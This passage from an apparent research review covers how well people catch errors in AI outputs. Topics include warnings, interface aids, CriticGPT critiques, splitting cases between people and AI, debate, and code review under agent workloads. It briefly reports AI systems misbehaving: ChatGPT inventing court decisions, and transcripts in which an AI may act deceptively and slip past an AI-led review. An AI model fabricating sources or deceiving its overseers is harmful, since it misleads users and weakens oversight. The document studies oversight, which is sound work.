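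Other trials also taught participants something about the subject, but did not isolate the effect of that teaching. He, Bharos and Gadiraju gave all their participants guidelines for recognising fake reviews that Lai, Liu and Tan had found useful in a 2020 study. Even with the guidelines and the classifier's help, participants were right only 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the classifier alone. The logic tutorial explained people's mistakes to them, but it had only four questions, which is very little training in reasoning.

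Subject training could also improve people's judgement of their own ability. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that unskilled people often overestimate themselves because they lack the knowledge needed to recognise their mistakes, and that training them in the skill reduced this overestimation. An analyst who learns how drug trials work may therefore become better at spotting errors and at judging which errors she can spot. To measure whether training improves error detection, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of reviewers and then compare the two halves' hit and false-alarm rates on the same AI outputs.

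### Whether the effects last and carry over

None of the results above shows that training helps for longer than a single session. Participants in Vicente and Matute's two online experiments finished in about 13 or 14 minutes. The logic trial took about half an hour and the debugging trial about 50 minutes, including the training. In the hiring study, participants made only four sets of choices. An analyst might read a warning on her first day and then review correct outputs for months, which could weaken any caution the warning had produced.

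In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. A trial of warnings could vary the time before a failure in the same way.

The tests also stayed close to what people had practised. Both trials by He and colleagues used new questions or reviews of the same kind, and participants in Bahner and colleagues' trial kept using the same sort of simulation. Vicente and Matute went slightly further in phase 2 by including five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These pictures had no right answer, so they showed whether people extended the AI's bias to new cases.

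In the second experiment, warned participants judged 59% of these pictures in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warnings in the first experiment made no reliable difference either. In the third, people who had worked with the AI leaned towards its bias more than those who had not. So there is no good evidence that a warning protects people even on slightly different pictures, let alone in another subject.

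Older psychological research tested calibration training more directly. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer questions, state how likely each answer was to be right, and study detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. People improved considerably, mostly after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

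Suppose the analyst is right about only 80% of the emissions figures she feels 90% sure of. With feedback, she learns to lower her confidence by ten points, which makes her perfectly calibrated on these figures. When she moves to drug trials, she is right about only 60% of the figures she feels 90% sure of. If she still subtracts ten points, she will claim to be 80% sure and be overconfident by 20 points, compared with 30 points without any training. To learn the right correction, she needs feedback on her judgements of drug trials. If Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results apply to her work, the first detailed round of feedback should bring most of the improvement.

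## Trials of interfaces and review aids

If people have to relearn calibration in every field, the analyst needs help from her first day with drug trials. Her employer could build that help into the software she uses to review the AI's output. The software can control when she sees the AI's answer and what appears beside it. It can also warn her about unusual documents or have a second AI do part of the checking.

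### Thinking before the advice appears

Some interfaces, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call cognitive forcing functions, make reviewers think before they can accept the AI's answer. One such design asks for the reviewer's own decision before showing the AI's advice, so she cannot save effort by simply accepting it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 study as evidence that requiring a decision first can reduce overreliance.

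The benefit of a better interface depends on how often the analyst's first answer is right. In the earlier example, she first judged 70 of 100 cases correctly in her old field and 30 of 100 in the new one, and kept 72% of those correct judgements when given wrong advice. If a better interface raised this share to 90%, she would end up with 63 right answers instead of 50 in the old field, but only 27 instead of 22 in the new one.

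People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still give up a right answer. In data that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, the participants who judged art all answered first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 17 points. No comparison group saw the advice immediately, so the loss might have been larger without the first answer.

Software can also hide the advice until the reviewer asks for it. An expert could then work undisturbed, but a newcomer has more reason to ask for advice and is less able to judge it. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues chose when to consult the language model but still reasoned less accurately when its suggestions were faulty.

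### Explanations for easy and hard decisions

An explanation should help a reviewer reject a wrong answer by showing the bad reasons behind it. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations do this equally well for easy and hard decisions. In the study, 200 online participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from the five options that Liu, Lai and Tan had used. A simple classifier suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion.

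The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong had scores from 0.10, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did. Each participant judged nine of these biographies alone and the other five with the classifier's wrong suggestions. The researchers had picked biographies on which most volunteers in a pilot study disagreed with the classifier, so participants who accepted its suggestion had probably not reached the same answer by themselves.

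People accepted far more wrong suggestions on hard biographies than on easy ones. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to do slight harm. The change in the highlights' effect with difficulty was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). Separate analyses of easy, medium and hard biographies found no reliable difference in how much the AI misled people with and without highlights, so the possible harm on hard biographies is especially uncertain.

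This pattern probably occurs because people need some idea of the right answer to see what is wrong with an explanation. Suppose the AI highlights "purchased electricity" beside a figure it has labelled direct emissions. An emissions analyst would see the mistake at once. But if the AI highlights "per protocol" beside the number of patients in a drug trial, the same analyst may not know that a per-protocol count usually leaves out patients who didn't follow the treatment plan.

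However, a hard decision is not the same as an unfamiliar subject. The difficulty score counts a decision as easy whenever most people give the same answer, even a wrong one, and a newcomer with a misconception may also find a decision easy. Zhang and colleagues mention a more direct comparison by Wang and Yin, who used one task participants knew more about and one they knew less about. Explanations of how each feature contributed to the prediction led to more appropriate reliance only in the more familiar task.

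Explanations can help with harder problems if they make the answer easy to verify. Zhang and colleagues cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which such explanations reduced overreliance on AI in the more complex mazes. Checking whether a marked route hits a wall is quick, even when solving the maze would take a long time. Few explanations of a drug trial would be as easy to check.

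The experiment with biographies does not show whether the highlights also raised false alarms, because the researchers did not analyse people's responses to the 14 correct suggestions. They had included these to give the classifier a believable accuracy of about 74%. Asking reviewers would not have revealed the problem either, since the 91 participants who completed a survey afterwards reported considering the AI's suggestion about as much on hard biographies as on easy ones.

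### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually justify their answers in fluent prose, whether or not the answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants took contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable, and they looked for sources to check its details.

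The researchers then tested these features with 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Each participant saw correct and wrong answers, some with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

Explanations made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. In signal detection terms, people needed more suspicion before they rejected an answer. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, though the increase in correct ones was smaller than with explanations. Sources therefore improved sensitivity, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Both features also made people more confident in their final answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

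People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. The researchers used naturally occurring contradictions, so the responses containing them may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Reviewers cannot rely on contradictions to reveal errors, since a model can give a wrong answer with a consistent explanation.

Sources can be irrelevant or invented, and a reviewer has to open them to find out. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked the links an AI search tool provided. A link to the right page of a drug trial report would save the analyst some searching, but she would still have to understand the page.

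### Signals that an input is unusual

Reviewers often do not know which inputs are outliers, meaning unlike the AI's training data. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, tested messages that give reviewers this information. In the online experiments, people saw an AI's numerical predictions and could adjust them. The best adjustments were larger for outliers than for ordinary cases.

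People who saw both ordinary cases and outliers made adjustments that were too similar for the two. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, warnings about outliers reduced this distance by 35% on average. Endorsements, which marked the ordinary cases, reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If participants in the second experiment started as far off as those in the first, both messages together would still have left them 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case.

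The simplest signal of this type uses the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data. If an AI learned from companies with between 500 and 90,000 employees, a mining company with 60 employees triggers a warning. The warnings also helped in a third experiment, which included cases only just outside the training range. But checking each feature separately misses unusual combinations. A company with 80,000 employees and a revenue of $2 million may be within both ranges, even though no company in the training data was anything like it.

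Photographs and text do not come with a short list of features to check, so developers may use the AI's confidence as the signal. An ordinary image classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into percentages. If it knows only cats and dogs,

confidence in "cat" = e^(cat score) ÷ [e^(cat score) + e^(dog score)]

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" might score a clear photograph of a cat 6 for cat and 3 for dog, which gives a confidence of 95%. It might score a squirrel only 1 for cat and −2 for dog, but the difference is again 3, so it also labels the squirrel a cat with 95% confidence.

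*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that lower their confidence on images outside their known categories. Developers can add such images to the training data and train the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the known categories for them. A classifier for cats and dogs should then give a picture of a squirrel about 50% for each.

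Harris and colleagues had 130 people check a classifier's labels on animal pictures in sets of 15, with 18 seconds per set. Every set contained five wrong labels, all marked with a yellow border to show low confidence. For one group, the errors were all on animals the classifier had not been trained to recognize, such as squirrels. For the other, they were cats labeled as dogs or dogs labeled as cats.

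| | Unknown animals | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, of five | 4.25 (85%) | 4.57 (91%) |
| Average time to correct an error | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

People corrected slightly fewer errors on unknown animals, perhaps because the yellow borders were so easy to understand that people relaxed. The researchers warn that such a small difference may be spurious. Every participant had the borders, so the experiment does not show how much they helped. Although the borders marked every error, many participants also double-checked the pictures with green borders, and one said that having to check every picture defeated the purpose of the AI.

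### When the signal fails

Those participants' caution would have been justified if the classifier had failed to detect some of its own errors. In earlier experiments that Harris and colleagues summarise, people performed worst with a classifier that was often wrong but highly confident.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an analyst who checks every figure catches 60% of the errors. If she checks only the figures that the software marks as doubtful, she has more time for each and catches 90% of the errors among them. She then catches more errors overall only if the software marks more than two-thirds (60 ÷ 90) of all wrong figures. That share could fall below two-thirds when she moves to an unfamiliar field such as drug trials, and she could not tell, because she no longer checks the unmarked figures.

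False warnings can also do harm. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same course paper with a fictitious report on how much of it an AI had written. Teachers who were told 87% rated the paper's quality, originality and logical structure lower than those who were told 7%. Some versions of the report also highlighted ordinary sentences in red, which strengthened several of these effects. A reviewer who sees a false warning might likewise find fault with a correct AI output, though the teachers in this study were grading a student's paper rather than checking an AI's answers.

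According to Zhang and colleagues, participants in Chiang and Yin's experiment relied more on the AI for unusual inputs because they thought their own performance was worse on those inputs. Even a justified warning that a document is unusual may therefore lead a newcomer to trust the AI more, unless it also explains that the AI is less reliable on such documents.

### Critiques written by an AI

An AI can also point out specific problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on errors in code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback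 (RLHF).

A longer critique tends to find more real bugs but also to invent more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating several candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours critiques that raise more problems. It works much like a lower criterion in a human reviewer.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with some of the programmers OpenAI paid to review ChatGPT's answers. These programmers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, although the people who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic model would sometimes miss. For ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

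McAleese and colleagues think the programmers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because of gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. These programmers knew Python but were sometimes new to the subject of the code.

Other programmers received CriticGPT's comments before they started and could keep, edit or delete them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These programmers wrote more thorough critiques than programmers working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. It seems that CriticGPT found most of the bugs and the programmers removed false alarms.

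This division of work requires a reviewer who can recognise an invented problem. A newcomer might keep a false comment because it sounds plausible, or delete a correct one because she does not understand it. The main tests used code with known bugs, so they did not measure how often the pairs would find fault with correct code.

CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated flawless. Most of these examples contained no code, unlike the critic's training data. The result is encouraging for new kinds of input, but the number of errors found does not measure how many the critic missed or invented.

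### Sharing the cases between people and an AI

An AI can take over the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people, instead of helping with every output. Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. A second AI checked the accuracy of each sentence 50 times, using web search. The researchers took the most common verdict and used the share of usable runs that gave it as the AI's confidence.

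The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters, whom the researchers had recruited online, judged 75.1% correctly, and a majority vote of several raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people changes overall accuracy by

share of cases left to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

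Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8 points). The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller.

The arrangement also limits how many of the AI's errors people can catch. The AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, of which about 111 were on the sentences left to people. The other 125 or so never reached a human reviewer, so even perfect raters could have caught at most about 47% of the errors.

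### Evidence, verdicts and opposing arguments

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people judge the doubtful sentences. Each group saw a different selection from the second AI's work. The percentages in the table show how often individual raters judged a sentence correctly.

| What the raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
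| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The full explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. If disagreeing with the AI's verdict counts as flagging it, the quotes lowered the false-alarm rate from 28.7% to 20.7% and left the hit rate at a little over 60%, so sensitivity rose from about 0.9 to 1.2. The quotes may have worked because people could judge the facts without being given a conclusion, though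 some wrong verdicts may also have come with good quotes.

Showing arguments for both verdicts was a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides. It did not measurably mislead the raters, but it did not help them either. It gave them about twice as much text to read as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored it. They also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

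Earlier debate experiments gave mixed results. In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and colleagues concluded in 2023 that debate does help people supervise unreliable experts. Jain and colleagues interpret this work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge does not. An analyst reviewing drug trials for the first time is in the same position as that judge. But McAleese and colleagues point out that such experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Judging a dispute about trial methods may require knowledge beyond what can be quoted from the text, which is enough to settle many disputes about a story.

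The benefit of quotes is uncertain. Of the nine kinds of help, only quotes significantly raised overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had worked and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would have appeared by chance about one time in five. In a further experiment, combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw quotes gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But many of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

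With practice, raters without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly in the last round, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotes no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made it worse. By analogy, quotes might help the analyst in her first weeks with drug trials and become unnecessary later.

### The same approach on harder subjects

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, shows that reviewers' performance depends heavily on what they know. The study tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants without special expertise. The questions included graduate-level science, long texts and transcripts in which an AI might be acting deceptively. On the main set of 952 test questions, a majority vote of participants got 49.9% right and the AI got 68.9%.

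The best way of dividing the questions between people and the AI got 69.3% right, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. That gain is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7% right, so leaving all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. In the experiment with Gemini's sentences, people had done better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. Giving reviewers the AI's uncertain cases could similarly go from raising accuracy to lowering it when they move to an unfamiliar subject, because the AI's low confidence does not add to what they know.

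The researchers showed participants the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose to 38.3%, ahead of the AI by less than one question in 122. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI had been right, but by only 5.3 points where the AI had been wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

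In another method, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on one set of graduate-level science questions. It also failed on all three sets of deception questions. The AI had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in the transcript was behaving suspiciously, so reviewers who answered only the questions it selected could not catch any deception.

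Deception was also where people seemed to have the most to contribute. In one of the three sets, they did slightly better than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%), and they noticed signs of manipulation that it missed. But the AI's confidence on the deception questions was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so confidence could not be used to choose which cases to leave to people.

### Errors caught, false alarms and time

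The trials measured different things, so they do not support a ranking of the designs. The table compares the designs' effects on errors and false alarms.

| Aid | Errors caught | False alarms | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | More on easy decisions | Not analysed | Little |
| Clickable sources | More | Fewer | Often the answer, as the questions were difficult |
| Low-confidence borders | 85% to 91%, with no comparison group | Not analysed | For one group, animals unknown to the AI |
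| AI-written critiques | More than people alone, about as many as the AI alone | Fewer invented bugs than the AI alone | Sometimes the Python library |
| Quotes without a verdict | No clear change | Fewer, until raters had more practice | Inputs that the AI was unsure about |
| Two likely answers | No clear change | Fewer | Often the subject |

Outlier warnings do not fit in the table because people adjusted numbers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The evidence on answering before the advice appears covers overreliance but not false alarms.

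The time that aids save is harder to compare. Raters in the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment judged about 25 sentences an hour. In the next round, they judged about 14, averaged over groups with and without help, but that round included only sentences on which the AI was less confident. Harder sentences could explain the slowdown. Dividing cases between people and the AI saves time more clearly, since people had to judge only 15% of the sentences, but it leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked.

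An employer could test whether an aid makes up for the knowledge analysts lack when they move to drug trials. It would give a random half of them links to the relevant pages and have all of them review the same figures, including some known errors. Repeating the test after a few months would show whether the links still help once the analysts have learned the subject.

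## Observations of review at work

Where no employer has run such a test, evidence about review at work comes mainly from interviews with reviewers and from records that organisations keep anyway. It covers conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, such as errors that can leave a child in danger if missed, work that piles up while a reviewer hesitates, and use of the same system for months or years. But the records seldom contain the correct answers, so researchers usually cannot compute hit and false-alarm rates. Researchers also rarely have a comparison group of similar people who reviewed the same cases without the AI. In one American county, a software fault provided a partial substitute for the correct answers.

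### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that used public records to estimate how likely each child was to be placed outside the home or reported again. The tool turned these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest one. If the score for placement outside the home was 18 or more, the case was also labeled "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

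Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). A family with a long history of contact with the authorities could therefore appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the inputs and scores, compared them with what workers had seen up to the end of 2017, and found that most of the scores shown had been right or nearly right.

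Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. Where the recalculated score did not justify the label, they overrode it in 43% of cases (their hit rate) and investigated the other 57%. Their false-alarm rate, the share of justified labels they overrode, must have been below 34%, but its exact value depends on how many labels were unjustified. If a fifth were, the false-alarm rate was about 32% and d′ was about 0.3. If half were, the rate was 25% and d′ was about 0.5. On either assumption, workers had only a limited ability to tell unjustified labels from justified ones.

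Workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They showed no clear response to overestimates, except among the highest scores.

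A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the tool's own recalculated score, which may also misjudge a family. Some scores differed only because the facts had changed, for example when a different adult became the suspected abuser. A worker may also have a good reason to override a correct score, such as when a high-risk family has recently been investigated.

Later decisions about services offer some support for the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. But the social workers who made these decisions may have relied on the same records as the call screeners. It is also unknown what an investigation would have found in the cases that workers closed.

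It is also unclear whether workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. They may have read the records and decided as they would have without the tool. Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%, which suggests that the tool influenced them. But if they investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, correct labels alone cannot explain the rise. Something else may have changed at the same time, though De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no policy change, or there may have been too few badly underestimated cases for a precise figure.

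### Why the call screeners may have done better than laboratory participants

The call screeners knew their job, and only the tool was new to them. They had heard the call and could check the records the tool took its inputs from, which included the correct values. A worker who saw a low score beside a long record of earlier reports had a specific reason to doubt the score. In many experiments, by contrast, participants have only the AI's answer and their own impression of the same picture or text.

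De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. New staff who learn the job with a score always on the screen may get less practice reading the records. The study did not compare workers with different amounts of experience, so the question remains open.

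The stakes may also have mattered, since every call concerned a real child. Workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels even though each override required a supervisor's approval. Beck and colleagues' online workers flagged slightly fewer figures when they had to type in a correction, which is a smaller obstacle than getting approval. The county did not vary the approval rule, so nobody knows how many more labels workers would have overridden without it.

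Even experienced people making high-stakes decisions sometimes correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

Reviewers can also correct individual outputs without discovering that the system is faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report that any worker traced the wrong scores to the missing inputs. They suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs, stopped consulting the original records, and missed more high-risk cases.

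### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers who use coding agents also review work in their own profession, but they can quickly end up reviewing code in a programming language or library they do not know. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers looked for frequent users at well-resourced companies, so developers elsewhere may find oversight harder.

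The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed files it must not delete, agreed on a plan with it and split tasks into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they read the changes, ran tests or asked another language model to judge the result. Their thoroughness depended on how they would use the code. One developer approved every line of code that other systems relied on, while others let the agent work without restrictions on prototypes.

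Reviewing took effort because the developers had not written the code themselves. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To save time, many took shortcuts:

- judging the agent's plan and assuming that the code followed it
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
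- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know

In the controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the defects in code that passed the tests, which shows the risk of relying on tests.

Reviewers' habit of trusting the agent on subjects they don't know matters most when they change fields. One developer said he usually had to trust the model about libraries he had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought it looked fine, but someone who doesn't know a language may only be able to judge whether the code looks plausible.

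A third developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement between two agents, like agreement between a person and an AI, is good evidence only if the two tend to make different mistakes. A newcomer to the subject has little way of knowing whether they do.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can fully review. A developer who skims a prototype may be making a sensible choice, since an error in it would do little harm. But the interviews cannot show how many errors reviewers missed, because people cannot report mistakes they never noticed.

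Records from open-source projects suggest that changes from people unfamiliar with the code do not always get extra scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to code that others can review before someone merges them into the project. Most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review. Outsiders, meaning contributors who did not own the code, submitted 67.5% of these AI-assisted pull requests and got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Among pull requests written without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. The outsiders who used AI may have picked easier tasks, so the comparison does not show that reviewers missed more of their errors.

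### When the work doubles

If AI speeds up writing code more than reviewing it, reviewers' time becomes scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. (Hao He is not the He who led the training trials.) In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

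In early 2025, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company increasingly relied on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
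|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of code that no person reviewed grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the table's first column applies to early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

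Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting. Reviewers also were not more lenient with AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The decline in human review seems to have affected the company's code in general.

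*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. AI may still have written some of the code in pull requests without traceable use.

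Long exposure could make reviewers worse even if they had enough time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They also argue that people who use AI for a long time lose the skills they need for oversight. The US health research agency AHRQ is similarly concerned that radiologists might gradually become less able to read scans without AI. Neither publication presents new data. He and colleagues' records cover 28 months, but workload and exposure to AI rose together, so we cannot tell from the records whether reviewers were tired of approving or just short of time.

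### Why flat merge and revert rates reveal little

The company's usual indicators showed little of this change. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures do not show that reviewers caught the errors.

A merge rate depends on how many changes reviewers reject, whether or not they reject the right ones. In an invented example, it stays the same although review gets much worse:

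| Per 100 pull requests | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 10 | 30 |
| Defective and rejected | 8 | 9 |
| Sound but rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Merged | 90 | 90 |
| Defective but merged | 2 | 21 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 30% |

Reviewers can also ask for a fix instead of rejecting a change. This makes the merge rate an even weaker measure of how well reviewers catch defects, because a pull request may be merged whether the reviewer had its defect fixed or missed it.

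A revert happens only if someone discovers a defect and decides to undo the whole change instead of writing a fix. In the example, developers would produce the same rate of one revert per 100 pull requests by reverting one of the two defects merged after careful review or one of the 21 merged after hurried review. Defects may also take longer to discover when fewer people have read the code. Problems such as hard-to-maintain code may never lead to a revert.

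He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. The researchers take this and the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out hidden problems. Quality may have held up because the AI wrote sound code or because the automated reviewers caught its defects. The records cannot show how much the human reviewers contributed.

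Override rates have the same weakness. Allegheny's 34% rate does not by itself show whether workers were correcting the tool or ignoring good advice.

An organisation can learn more by having experts recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. Suppose reviewers flag 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 60 of the flagged ones really are wrong. Experts then recheck 90 of the 900 accepted outputs and find four errors, which suggests about 40 missed errors in total. The estimated hit rate is

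60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

With only four errors in the sample, this estimate is rough, but a merge or override rate provides no estimate at all.

### Invented citations in court

In court, an opponent has a strong incentive to find errors that a reviewer missed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed. Checking would have been easy, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database within minutes.

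The lawyer who did the research had practised for about 30 years, mostly in state courts. This case was in federal court and involved an international treaty on air travel. He was unfamiliar with both the subject and ChatGPT, which he used for the research. He searched for one of the decisions and could not find it, but thought it might be unpublished. It had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. His colleague signed the filing without checking the citations.

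He could have discovered the error without knowing the treaty if a short warning had told him that this type of error was possible. But such errors have continued even after the problem became known. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about invented material in court filings, which had passed 500 entries by late 2025. Many of these cases involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to check a citation.

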